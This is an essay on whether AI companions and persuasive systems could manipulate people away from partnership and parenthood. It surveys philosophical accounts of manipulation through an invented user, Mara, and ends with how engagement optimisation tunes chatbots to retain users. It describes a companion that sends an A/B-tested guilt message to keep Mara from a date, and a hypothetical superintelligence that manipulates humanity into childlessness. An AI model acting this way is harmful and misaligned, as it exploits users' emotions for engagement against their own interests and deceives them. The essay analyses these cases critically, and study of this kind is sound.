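# Manipulation and legitimate influence when AI steers people away from partnership and parenthood

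## What would a voluntary end to human reproduction mean?

In a voluntary end to human reproduction, people would choose to stop having children, and humanity would die out as those already alive died natural deaths. Philosophers have argued about the prospect since the nineteenth century. In 1874 the English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong in one person's celibacy, but he thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". The German pessimist Philipp Mainländer, writing in the same period, recommended such a refusal. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, a present-day environmentalist group whose motto is "May we live long and die out", also recommends it.

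All of them had in mind people who decide the future of the species. Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction without anyone choosing it. Chatbots already serve some people as friends and lovers. If such systems became much more attractive, and also came to advise people and run the services through which they find homes, jobs and dates, fewer couples might form and fewer children might be born. Someone untroubled by this might argue that humanity could end without violence because people who live among attractive AI systems stop having children, and that such an end would wrong nobody.

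### Three claims in one sentence

That sentence combines three claims. The first is that the end is peaceful, meaning that it comes without killing, force or threats. The second, which it takes for granted, is that the end is voluntary, meaning that each childless person chose to be childless with adequate understanding, real alternatives and nobody else controlling the choice. The third is that the outcome is acceptable, meaning that nobody has a just complaint about it and nobody had a duty to prevent it.

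Each of these can be true while the others are false. Suppose the two hundred inhabitants of an island have no children, so that it stands empty within a century or so. If they stayed childless because the only doctor falsely told every couple that their babies would die of a hereditary disease, the island emptied peacefully, but their choices were not voluntary because they rested on a lie. If the islanders instead knew all the facts and liked the idea of being the last, but kept a gunboat to fire on any settlers who tried to land with families, each islander's childlessness was voluntary, but the island did not empty peacefully. The island might also have emptied because the sea was about to cover it and soldiers carried off the inhabitants who refused to leave. Most people would accept that outcome, although it came about by force and against the inhabitants' will.

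The outcome can also be hard to accept even if it is peaceful and freely chosen. Islanders who choose to have no children may grow old with nobody to nurse them, and a language that only they speak may be lost when they die.

If AI led people to stop having children without forcing them, that wouldn't show that they had chosen freely. A doctor who lies to a patient uses no force either. Misleading, pressuring and exploiting people fall between force and honest reason-giving, and are usually called manipulation. An AI system could steer people away from parenthood using only these methods.

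### What demographers count

The standard measure of childbearing is the total fertility rate. By the United Nations definition, which Our World in Data's *Fertility rate, total* (2024) reproduces, it is the average number of live births that a hypothetical group of women would have by the end of their reproductive years if they lived through those years at the birth rates of a single period and none of them died along the way. To compute it, statisticians sort women into five-year age groups, from 15–19 up to 45–49, find the yearly births per woman in each group, add up the seven figures and multiply by five, because a woman spends five years in each group:

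TFR = 5 × (f₁₅₋₁₉ + f₂₀₋₂₄ + … + f₄₅₋₄₉)

Invented rates of 10, 60, 100, 90, 45, 12 and 1 births per 1,000 women a year add up to 318 per 1,000, and multiplying by five gives 1.59 children per woman.

The rate may not match any actual woman's life, because it measures a single period. It falls when women postpone births, even if they all have the children later. It also doesn't record women's reasons. A woman who has decided against children, a woman who is waiting, and a woman who has looked for a partner for ten years without luck all add zero to the year's births.

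Replacement level is the fertility rate at which each generation has just enough children to replace itself, keeping the population constant in the long run without migration. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) puts it at 2.1 births per woman. Two children replace the two parents, and the extra 0.1 makes up for slightly more boys than girls being born and for girls who die before they can have children. Replacement level is therefore higher where mortality is higher.

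The world as a whole is now close to that line. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the global fertility rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. Of 237 countries and areas, 131 had rates below 2.1 in 2024, and they held 68 per cent of the world's people, according to *Did you know?*, a short item in N-IUSSP, the online magazine of the International Union for the Scientific Study of Population. Low fertility is therefore already common. Inter Press Service, a news agency, reported a global rate of 5.3 in 1963, so about two-thirds of the decline since then took place by 1990, long before companion chatbots were available. Whether AI has added to the decline is a separate empirical question.

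Any effect of AI companions on births would probably come through changes in coupling, the formation of lasting romantic partnerships, married or not. Inter Press Service lists marriage rates and the search for a suitable partner among many influences on fertility, along with economic insecurity, contraception, education, work and personal goals. Many couples have no children, and some single people do, so a fall in coupling is only some evidence about future births.

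### Dying out and being gone

The philosophical vocabulary for a gentle extinction comes largely from David Benatar, a South African philosopher and the best-known defender of antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. In *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar (2006) argued that coming into existence is always a serious harm, and that it would be better if humanity became extinct because no new people were born. He bases this on an asymmetry in which the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who misses it.

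Benatar distinguishes two ways a species can go extinct. In a killing-extinction, humans or natural forces kill its members until none remain. In a dying-extinction, its members live out their lives and are not replaced. Killing-extinction cuts lives short, and humans who carried it out without justification would wrong their victims. A natural death at the end of a full life may be sad, but nobody has done anything wrong.

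Benatar's distinction depends on whether lives end early, although people sometimes describe it as one between forced and free extinction. A government that secretly put a sterilising drug into the water supply would bring about a dying-extinction, and so would an AI system that lied to everyone about the risks of childbirth. Showing that AI-driven childlessness would count as dying-extinction therefore establishes that it spares lives, but leaves open whether anyone chose it.

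Benatar also accepts that dying out would be painful. The last generation would lose its hopes for a future beyond itself, and would live in a society with no younger people to grow the crops, keep order, run the hospitals or bury the dead. He considers a "phased extinction", in which people go on having a limited number of children so that fewer are left to suffer this at the end. He replies to the general worry that some last generation will suffer this way whenever extinction comes, and that an earlier end spares all the generations in between. This reply can persuade only readers who already agree that those generations are better off unborn.

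Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of thinking about human extinction, draws a different line, between Going Extinct, which is a process, and Being Extinct, which is the state that follows. The two stand to each other roughly as dying stands to being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad in so far as it brings suffering or cuts lives short against people's will. Torres sorts the remaining disagreement into three positions:

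- Equivalence views hold that the badness of the process is the whole story. If everyone freely declined to have children and nobody suffered for it, there would be nothing bad about the extinction that resulted.
- Further-loss views add the losses that come with the state itself, such as the happiness of all the people who would have lived, unfinished projects in science and art, or the disappearance of the only known beings who can act for moral reasons. On these views even a free and painless ending could be a disaster. Sidgwick belongs here.
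- Pro-extinctionist views hold that Being Extinct would be better than carrying on. Benatar belongs here, and like most who share the position he rules out killing as a means.

Torres leans towards an equivalence view, and so, in effect, does anyone who says that a gentle ending would wrong nobody. Defenders of this position include Jan Narveson, a utilitarian who counts only effects on people who do or will exist. He concluded in 1967 that humanity has no duty to perpetuate itself. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a related conclusion in 2017 from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. She argued that nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if that principle had no involuntary bad effects on people now living, so the extinction would not be wrong.

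That argument depends heavily on the word "involuntary". For an equivalence theorist, the acceptability of a childless future depends almost entirely on how people came to be childless and on how the last of them fare. Torres points out that knowing they are the last could itself cause people a kind of despair that ordinary disasters do not, which is a harm even on the view under which extinction is least troubling. A further-loss theorist could grant that every choice was free and still object. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, contrasts Benatar's verdict with the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit's hope that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good", and remarks that "might" falls well short of "will". Nothing about AI companions settles whether Benatar or Parfit is right.

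Torres has also discussed a similar case, in which a superintelligent system with an extraordinary gift for social manipulation convinces everyone on Earth that Benatar is right. People stop having children, and the species dies out over about 120 years. Torres thinks this is unlikely but not impossible, and that equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection if the system had used good arguments and coerced nobody. (Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, sketched a related scenario in 2017, which he called benevolent artificial antinatalism.) But the system in Torres's example is gifted at manipulation, and a system could avoid coercion without giving anyone a good argument. The favourable verdict would not apply in that case.

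### Successors

Some people are calm about the end of *Homo sapiens* because they expect something to come after it. Torres (Salon, 2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. If humans dwindled away while intelligent machines carried on, the extinction would be terminal but not final.

The philosopher Derek Shiller defended a replacement of this kind in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017. He argued that if we could make artificial beings whose lives would go much better than ours, we ought to arrange our own extinction and leave them the planet's resources. Such proposals alarm Torres, who sees them as a form of pro-extinctionism favoured by powerful people in the technology industry. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres distinguishes two camps of pro-extinctionists. Radical environmentalists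 hope that nobody will take our place, since intelligent successors might go on wrecking the natural world. The other camp wants posthumans to inherit the Earth and would consider human extinction without successors a profound tragedy.

Worthy successors could affect whether the outcome is acceptable, because they might make up for some of the losses that further-loss theorists care about. But they would not make anyone's childlessness more voluntary, even if a machine that tricked people out of having families went on to do great things.

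### Mara, and three kinds of influence

Talk of humanity dying out obscures the individuals who would make that choice. One of them might be Mara, an invented 29-year-old who has no partner and wants a child "someday". She is a harder case than someone who has thought it over and wants no children, because an influence could leave her childless just by delaying parenthood, without changing what she wants.

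AI could influence her in three ways. One is through a companion, a conversational system she uses as a friend, lover or confidant. Suppose she tries one after a run of bad dates. It remembers what she told it last week and never gets tired, and the company that sells it earns more the longer she stays. The people she meets start to seem flaky and dull by comparison, and after a while she stops meeting them, though nobody has argued to her against having children. Such companions exist, and some users report being in love with them. It is a hypothesis that these attachments keep large numbers of people from forming couples.

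A persuasive system works by changing a person's opinions. Mara asks an AI assistant whether she should have a child at all, and over several months of conversation it convinces her that she should not. It may have openly given her sound reasons, or it may have learned what frightens her and kept bringing it up. People can already ask a chatbot this question, but a system that persuades whole populations not to have children is, so far, a thought experiment.

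The influence may instead come from a redesigned environment, where housing, work, media, dating services or prices are arranged so that staying single or childless becomes easier or more attractive. Mara's city builds mostly one-person flats, her employer's software rewards staff who are always available, and her dating service does best when its customers keep searching. All of this can influence her even if she never talks to a machine about her private life. Companies and governments have long shaped such surroundings, with and without AI, and often without considering birth rates. A society-wide environment that AI systems arrange so that most people end up without children is still hypothetical.

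The full scenario, in which births stop everywhere, goes far beyond all of this, since no country has stopped having children. Humanity could also go extinct without everyone abstaining, if the global birth rate stayed below replacement for long enough. But the decline would have to continue for many generations without reversal. Mara's situation does not depend on that happening. Many people today are single at 29 and hope for a child, and one can ask whether a companion, an adviser or a city has treated her fairly without knowing whether humanity will last.

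## What separates manipulation from legitimate influence?

Mara is getting dressed for a date when she gets a message from her AI companion: "I'll be so lonely without you tonight." She hesitates, cancels the date and spends the evening chatting with the companion. Nobody forced her to stay in or gave her an argument for doing so. Whether this was manipulation depends partly on where the message came from and partly on what manipulation is, which philosophers have disagreed about since the late 1970s.

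Say that the software chose the message because similar messages had kept users in the conversation longer in earlier tests. No employee wrote or approved it, and the software does not feel lonely. Mara knows that she is talking to a program and can see that the message asks her to stay, but she knows nothing of the tests. (The case is invented; researchers have separately measured what real companion apps do when users try to leave.)

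Manipulation is neither rational persuasion, which means openly offering what one takes to be good reasons, nor coercion, which uses force or a threat that nobody could reasonably expect the target to resist. But a lot of ordinary influence is also neither, and much of it is harmless. For example, Mara's date wears his best shirt to impress her, though it gives her no evidence of what he is like on other days, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation.

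The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. Noggle takes part in this debate himself and has proposed two of the main accounts.

### Getting past reason, or out of sight

The old and natural idea that manipulation bypasses people's reasoning entirely is too narrow. It fits hardly anything except subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine it, where the words "Drink Coke" flash by too fast to notice and the audience goes out and buys some. Real subliminal advertising is probably far less effective. People who are guilt-tripped or nagged still think, often quite hard, about whether to give in.

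Broadening the definition of manipulation to cover every influence that works by something other than reasons would include too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic warnings about smoking, which may tell smokers nothing new and still don't seem manipulative. It also doesn't seem manipulative for a parent to appeal to a child's feelings by asking how she would feel if somebody did the same thing to her.

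The philosopher Moti Gorin thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), he describes a man who plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. So that you will believe it, the man spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country, and he never tells the lie. Gorin holds that the man was manipulating you all along, although you reasoned correctly and everything he told you was true. One could reply that he was only preparing to manipulate you. But if Gorin is right, a companion could manipulate Mara through months of excellent advice, as long as the purpose of the advice was to make her trust the companion later.

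Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed another account in 2019, which has greatly influenced work on technology. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in a way they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Framing effects fit this definition well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when told that 10 per cent die, and few notice that the wording has influenced them. Policy documents tend to define manipulation similarly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding.

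Nagging is a difficult case for the view that manipulation must be hidden. A parent whose teenager has asked for a new phone forty times knows exactly what the teenager is doing and why. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, make the same point about guilt trips: people can be fully aware that someone is working on their guilt, and still feel guilty and give in. According to Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Susser and his colleagues would classify such open influences as persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or as coercion. This keeps their definition intact but implies that guilt trips aren't manipulation, even though they are among the first examples people give when they explain the word.

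There is also a moral objection to the hidden-influence view. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Michael Klenk (2024), a philosopher of technology at Delft, warns that the view shifts part of the burden from the manipulator to the victim, because an influence no longer counts as manipulation once the victim has seen through it. A company could put a small notice under the message to Mara, explaining that its software had picked these words to keep her online. If she read the notice and stayed in anyway, feeling just as guilty, the message would not count as manipulation on this view.

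### Trickery and pressure

In 1996, Noggle compared beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that can be in better or worse positions. A belief should be true and relevant, and fear should be in proportion to the danger. A manipulator tries to move someone's levers away from where they ought to be. Shakespeare's Iago is the standard example, since he gives Othello false beliefs, groundless suspicions and a jealousy that Desdemona's conduct doesn't justify. The philosopher Claudia Mills had similarly argued in 1995 that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Anne Barnhill added in 2014 that the resulting faults in belief, desire or emotion are typically not in the target's own interest.

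Noggle defines influence as manipulative if it moves people away from what the influencer thinks is ideal for them. He had a good reason to use the influencer's own standard, because lying works the same way: a liar asserts what he himself believes to be false. But the definition has some strange results. Werner imagines a man called Egon who sincerely believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state whenever those people serve him. By this definition, Egon never manipulates anyone, whatever he does to them, because he never moves them away from what he regards as their ideal.

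Noggle accepted a milder result of the same kind. He held that children who sulk to get attention are not manipulating anyone if they really believe they are entitled to it. By the same reasoning, a possessive flatmate who tells Mara how lonely he will be tonight is not manipulating her if he thinks she owes him her evenings. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, use an objective standard. They avoid the problem raised by Egon's case, but they must then say how much guilt is objectively appropriate when a flatmate, or a program, claims to be lonely.

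Defining manipulation as trickery also leaves out cases in which nobody is misled. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives the example of Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." He may mean it, and her alarm may be appropriate, but this is still emotional blackmail.

Pressure accounts, which define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, start from cases like Mark's. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), one of the earliest long philosophical treatments of manipulation, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is a good idea, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. He could have refused without great difficulty, so the doctor did not coerce him,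 but he agreed because refusing would have been awkward, not for any medical reason.

Manipulation does not always involve pressure. Iago manipulates Othello by leaving Desdemona's handkerchief where it will mislead him, without putting any pressure on him. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation among others.

Some writers join the accounts with an "or". Joel Rudinow did so in 1978, defining manipulation as influencing people by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. Kenton and colleagues did the same for AI language systems in 2021, with a list that covered bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. Such a list catches most cases but doesn't explain why they belong together, and Klenk points out a practical problem. A disclaimer might deal with hidden influence but do nothing about pressure, so a company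 that promised to build a non-manipulative companion would have to specify each time which kind of manipulation it had removed.

### Reasons, mistakes and indifference

Several newer accounts try to explain what trickery and pressure have in common. One possibility is that both interfere with people's ability to act on the reasons they have. In 2018 Gorin defined manipulation as a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. In 2025 Massimo Renzo described it as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason.

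In an earlier article, Gorin describes a presidential candidate who cares only about cutting greenhouse gases, a policy the voters do not want. She asks her pollsters which other policies are popular, argues for those persuasively and wins. Even if the popular policies were right and her voters reasoned well in supporting them, Gorin thinks she manipulated them, because she would have argued just as persuasively for the opposite if the polls had been different.

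The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are many kinds of reasons, so we need to specify which ones manipulation interferes with. Mara, for example, wants a child someday, which is a reason to go on the date, but she is also tired and would probably enjoy a night in more. The message pulled her away from her reasons if those are whatever serves her long-term aims, but it may have helped her see them if they are whatever would make tonight pleasant.

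Noggle's more recent proposal, the Mistake Account (2025), is that manipulation works by getting people to make a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state. In pressure, it is *akrasia*, or acting against one's own better judgement. A parent who thinks a new phone is a waste of money but buys it after repeated requests, to get some peace, fits the account well. Carola's case fits less well because, as Jongepier and Klenk observe, pressure often gives people a good practical reason to yield. If Carola believes that Mark will hurt himself if she refuses, eating his unpleasant lunch may be what she judges best, and it's hard to say what mistake she has made.

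Klenk thinks the common factor in manipulation lies in the manipulator, who wants to affect someone and does not care whether the chosen method shows that person any reasons. He first called this negligence and later indifference. To avoid manipulating someone, an influencer must use a method that reveals reasons to them and be prepared to replace any method that doesn't. Pictures and outbursts of emotion can reveal reasons, as arguments can. The influencer need not be particularly concerned for the other person's welfare. Klenk does not think a marketer manipulates people by putting up a poster with the true benefits of a new medicine, even if he does not care what happens to those who read it.

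Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as talk produced without regard for whether it is true. The account covers Mark, Iago and the sulking child, since none of them chose his method to help the other person understand. It may best fit a recommender system that shows people another video because that keeps them watching.

This account may cover too much. A text generator produces words because they are likely to follow the words before them, not because they show the reader reasons. Klenk admits that every generative AI system might therefore count as manipulative, which would erase the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses of the technology. He also accepts that lovers and parents of small children manipulate all the time, often quite innocently, and Jongepier and Klenk concede that the account may be rather far from what people ordinarily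 mean by manipulation.

Shlomo Cohen gave up on definitions of this kind in a 2025 book. He argues that no feature is common to all manipulation and only to manipulation, and that cases resemble the clearest examples more or less closely. The metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism ties them together. It fits an influence to the degree that the influence has features such as these: the influencer intends to work the target in this way, gets into the target's head, exploits a psychological weakness, is not open about it, produces effects the target does not want, and departs from what one would expect in the situation.

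Cohen's account explains rather well why every strict definition has run into counterexamples, but it makes the concept very wide. Someone who puts a nervous guest at ease by any means other than reasoning counts as manipulating the guest. Cohen accepts this and concludes that manipulation is not typically bad. People who use the word as an accusation may feel that he is describing something else.

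### Eight verdicts on one message

Applied to Mara's message, with the facts as described, the accounts give these results:

| Account | Is the message manipulation? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No, taken literally | Mara reads the plea and thinks about it |
| Hidden influence | Depends on what must be hidden | The plea is open, but the testing behind it isn't |
| Trickery | No, unless someone meant to mislead her | It suggests a loneliness that nobody feels, but by nobody's design |
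| Pressure | Yes, mildly | Going out now costs her some guilt |
| Failure to track reasons | No, unless someone meant to interfere | Gorin and Renzo both require a deliberate act |
| Mistake | Yes, if she stays in by mistake | She pities someone who isn't there, or acts against her better judgement |
| Indifference | Yes | The software chose the message because it works |
| Cluster | To a fair degree | It plays on her kindness and is partly opaque, but no one intends it |

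The verdicts differ because the accounts depend on different facts. Whether an influence is hidden depends on what Mara can see, and whether it causes a mistake depends on what she thinks. Trickery depends on what somebody else was trying to do, and indifference depends on how the message was selected. Changing one fact can therefore change one verdict without changing another. If a product manager had written the line knowing that nobody would be lonely, it would be trickery. If Mara had read about the tests in a newspaper, the influence would no longer be hidden in any sense, but Klenk would still call it manipulation. The verdict on Noggle's mistake view also depends on how the view is worded. Klenk reports that an earlier version required the manipulator to intend the mistake, and under that version the message would not count as manipulation.

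Whether a sentence is manipulative depends as much on the speaker as on the words. Suppose Mara's flatmate says the same sentence because he has had a miserable week and really will be lonely. His loneliness is a reason for her to stay, though perhaps not a strong one, and telling her about it lets her weigh it. On nearly every account, he would not be manipulating her. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which can be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation. He doubts that software could reliably detect manipulation from a text's wording alone, since so much depends on how and why somebody produced it.

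It may not be necessary to settle on one definition of manipulation. Barnhill has suggested that, for practical purposes, one can identify the feature that made people complain of manipulation and then ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. Mara can object to at least three such features of the message she received. It falsely suggests that someone will suffer if she goes out. It works on her kindness. And the software selected it for its effect on her, regardless of whether staying in made sense for her.

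### Does manipulation need a manipulator?

Half of the verdicts depend on intention, and an automatically tuned system may have no intentions. The philosopher Marcia Baron asks us to imagine someone apologising, "I'm so sorry that I manipulated you, I didn't realise I was doing it." The apology sounds odd, which suggests that manipulation is intentional. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two requirements that one might draw from this. The general requirement is only that a manipulator be capable of having intentions, while the specific one is that the manipulator have an intention with a certain content, such as leading somebody astray.

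The specific requirement looks too strong. Baron herself thinks it is enough for manipulators to aim to get what they want from someone and be reckless about how they do it, and they need not be aware of this aim. Kate Manne describes a woman named Joan who showers expensive presents on relatives who neglect her. The presents are a way of making them feel guilty, though Joan would sincerely deny it. Small children also manipulate their parents long before they can form elaborate plans about other people's mental states.

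Joan and the child do want something, but it is much less clear that a program does. Suppose a company's software sends "Have fun!" to half of the users who mention going out, and "I'll be so lonely without you tonight" to the other half. The second group keeps chatting for longer, so the software sends everyone the second message from then on. This is an A/B test, a comparison of two versions on live users, and Klenk notes that companies can have the winning version installed automatically, so nobody ever has to look at it. The result may be a design that we would immediately call manipulative if a person had chosen it.

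This system's instructions concern the length of conversations, and nobody told it to keep anyone single or childless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several ways to describe such a case, and they have quite different consequences for Mara.

One could say that manipulation requires no intention or other state of mind. On this view, whether a message manipulates someone depends on how it affects them, not on the instructions behind it. A population could then be manipulated into childlessness even if no person or machine had aimed at that. But nobody thinks sunny weather manipulates people, even though it gets them to spend money they meant to save, so this view needs some other way to limit what counts as manipulation.

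At the other extreme, one could say that manipulation requires intention and conclude that there was no manipulation. Billions of such messages might then reduce births to zero without anyone having manipulated anyone, though people could still complain of harm or carelessness. This answer is hard to accept because of the incentive it creates, since a company could clear itself of manipulation just by dismissing the employee who used to choose the messages and letting software choose them.

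One compromise is to reserve "manipulation" in its full sense for beings with intentions. Pepp and colleagues proposed in 2022 that technology manipulates in a looser sense, and Sven Nyholm proposed the same year that it exerts "manipulation-like" influence. These descriptions are accurate enough, and Mara would have the same grounds for wanting the messages to stop. But the compromise leaves open the question she would most like answered, which is whether anybody has wronged her.

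Klenk gives a more definite answer, because he thinks indifference can be a matter of function. The function of a button that offers the next video is to keep people watching, not to reveal reasons, whether or not anybody has thought about it. The message to Mara has the same kind of function, so by his account it manipulated her into staying in. Yet Klenk, like most writers on the subject, counts only influence directed at some goal, not purely accidental effects. His account therefore covers keeping Mara at home, which served the goal of longer conversations, but not her having no children ten years later, which serves no goal that the system has.

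So on this view, manipulation could leave her childless even though nothing manipulated her into not having children. Similarly, a swindler who talks a man out of his savings has not manipulated him into missing his daughter's wedding, even if the man misses it because he can't pay the fare. The swindler may still be responsible for the man's absence, particularly if he knew about the wedding.

The remaining answer is that a system manipulates if the people who built it intended it to, or took too little care to prevent it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), an article on chatbots and European law, goes further and argues that a system can take its incentive and even its intention to manipulate from its designer, though it concedes that this becomes complicated when the system acts independently of the people who made it. How this applies to childless people depends on what the designers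 could have foreseen. Engineers who instruct a program to maximise evening conversations with single people should expect it to find a way to keep them at home, but a drop in the birth rate would be much harder to foresee.

What a company can foresee also changes over time. Once someone there has read the winning message and left it in place, or has seen evidence that users are giving up dating, the result is no longer an accident of the software. Baron's combination of a goal and recklessness about the means then accurately describes the company.

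The indifference and careless design accounts work best together, since indifference describes what happened to Mara and careless design explains who is to blame. Neither requires her to believe that the software plotted against her. Klenk's account is still too broad, but he has suggested narrowing it in practice by comparing what a system did with what it would have done if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A companion built to help Mara think might have asked whether she was looking forward to the date. The more the actual message differs from that question, the stronger the evidence of indifference.

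### Why it is wrong, when it is

Allen Wood has objected to defining manipulation as wrongful influence, because moral argument needs facts that give us reasons to condemn something. If "manipulative" only meant "wrongfully influencing", calling a message manipulative would repeat the complaint without supporting it.

Harm plainly makes manipulation worse, but hardly any philosophers hold that it is the only thing that makes manipulation wrong, because manipulation can seem wrong even when its target benefits. Mara may have missed someone she would have been happy with, but the date might equally have been awful. Even if she was better off without it, there still seems to be something wrong with the message. Most people react the same way when somebody manipulates them for their own good.

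A second explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own values and reasons. The message didn't change Mara's values, but it interfered with her acting on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this explanation with a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend uses a manipulative trick to stop her. He is helping her carry out her own decision, so it is odd to say he undermines her autonomy, yet an honest way of helping would have been better. A defender can answer that the trick undermines her autonomy for an evening but protects it in the long run. Sarah Buss rejects the explanation, arguing that autonomy has rather little to do with what is wrong with manipulation, partly because courtship is full of manipulation.

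A third explanation is that manipulators use people, and many people who discover that they were manipulated say they feel used. Mills wrote that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", useful for the effects they produce. The complaint goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat persons merely as means. Renzo adds that a manipulator needs the victim to keep thinking and choosing, and uses that ability for the manipulator's own purposes. He applies this to well-meant manipulation too, since the manipulator still imposes an end that the other person had no chance to accept or refuse.

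Respect for persons shouldn't require people to use only dispassionate argument, since that would rule out most of what friends say to each other. Software can't respect or disrespect Mara, but the people who decided to release it to her can, so this explanation needs the careless designer too. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which fits a companion app well. A company that sells a program as a friend invites its customers to expect what they would expect of a friend, and a friend would generally be pleased that Mara had a date.

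Noggle now thinks manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. One objection is that people feel foolish after making a mistake but tend to feel violated by someone after being manipulated.

Sophie Gibert's explanation, from 2023, is the most radical. She denies that there is anything wrong with manipulation as such. When a case of manipulation is wrong, that is because it infringes some other right, and nothing is left over once we have named the right. For Mara this might be a right not to be deceived about whether anyone will suffer, or a right that others not use her private confidences to work out what will keep her at home. If neither right exists, Gibert would say that the message did her no wrong, however shabby it looks. Her view obliges her to find an independent right behind every clear case of wrongful manipulation, and that is hard to do for a guilt trip made up entirely of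 true statements. (Cass Sunstein has gone the opposite way and proposed a legal right against manipulation itself.)

Which explanation is right matters a good deal for a society that stops having children. If manipulation is wrong only because it harms people, nobody can judge the messages before knowing whether people are worse off without families, which is disputed and surely varies from person to person. But if it is wrong because it treats people as devices, the message to Mara was wrong the night it arrived, even if she goes on to live a long and contented life alone.

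### Can a good end outweigh it?

The usual view is that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, which means that it always counts against an action but can be outweighed. Very few philosophers think it is wrong whatever the consequences. If an interrogator can get a terrorist to reveal where the bomb is by playing on her feelings, most people would want him to do it. Breaking a promise is also *pro tanto* wrong. Someone who misses a lunch appointment to take a neighbour to hospital has done the right thing, but she still owes her friend an apology.

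A *prima facie* wrong is weaker. There is a presumption against it, but in some circumstances the presumption disappears and the act isn't wrong at all. For example, a footballer who tricks the goalkeeper into diving the wrong way does him no wrong. Baron combines the two ideas, holding that manipulation is presumptively wrong and that, where the presumption stands, other considerations can still outweigh the wrong.

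Gorin thinks the presumption fails more often than this. He describes a doctor who phrases the options so that a severely depressed patient will choose what the patient would have chosen when well. Gorin calls this manipulation but thinks it is not even *pro tanto* wrong, because the patient is not responding properly to reasons and has good reason to make that choice.

The main practical difference is whether one has to look for a more honest method. Suppose Mara is about to meet a former boyfriend who used to hit her, and the companion's message about being lonely keeps her at home. If manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, the good result justifies the message only if nothing more honest would have worked. Reminding her of what she wrote about him last month probably would have worked, and the companion could have done that because it has a record of their conversations.

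The same test applies to much larger goals. Someone who agrees with Benatar that it would be better if no more people were born might think this important enough to justify manipulating people out of parenthood. A government worried about empty schools might want AI companions to make single people feel guilty about not having children. Whether or not these goals are as good as their supporters believe, the supporters could make their case honestly and let people decide. That would doubtless change fewer minds, but manipulation can't be justified by its greater effectiveness, because the people an honest case fails to convince are those whose judgement the manipulation is meant to bypass. A company that only wants Mara to chat for another hour doesn't even have a goal of comparable importance.

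## Do AI companions manipulate their users?

Real companies tune chatbots to keep people talking, as the fictional company in Mara's case did. Researchers have recorded the messages companion apps send to users who try to leave, but it is harder to show that the tuning causes those messages.

### How engagement optimization works

Engagement optimization starts with something a computer can count. An app can't record whether a conversation did Mara any good, but it can record how long she stayed. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a technical paper on chat models, treats a user as engaged at a given moment if he or she interacts with the app shortly before or after it. Averaging this over everyone in a test group gives the group's engagement E at time t. Dividing that by the figure for a control group, which talks to a different model, gives the engagement ratio:

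r(t) = E_test(t) / E_control(t)

A ratio above 1 means that the new model retains users better. Interest in any chatbot fades, so the developers also fit a curve, αt^γ, to each group, where α sets the level of engagement and γ sets how quickly it declines. They chose this measure because good conversations tend to keep people talking longer. That is probably true, but guilt and suspense also keep people talking, and the ratio would not distinguish between these causes.

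The developers then need different replies to compare, which a language model can supply because it can answer the same message in many ways. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes one way of choosing among them. The developers train a second program, called a reward model, to score replies. In place of human grades for each reply, they can use signals from past conversations, such as whether the user kept writing afterwards. The chatbot then drafts several answers to each new message, and the user sees only the one that the reward model scores highest. In live tests, this raised user retention for GPT-J, a language model that is small by current standards, by more than 30 per cent.

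Besides selecting among a chatbot's replies, developers can use reinforcement learning to adjust the model itself so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), the score was the predicted chance that a user would leave a "Love" reaction on a message. The developers randomly assigned users to an unadjusted, moderately adjusted or aggressively adjusted model, and tested each on at least a million prompts. Giving the score more weight led to more Love reactions, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A company can then start the next round of tests from the winning version.

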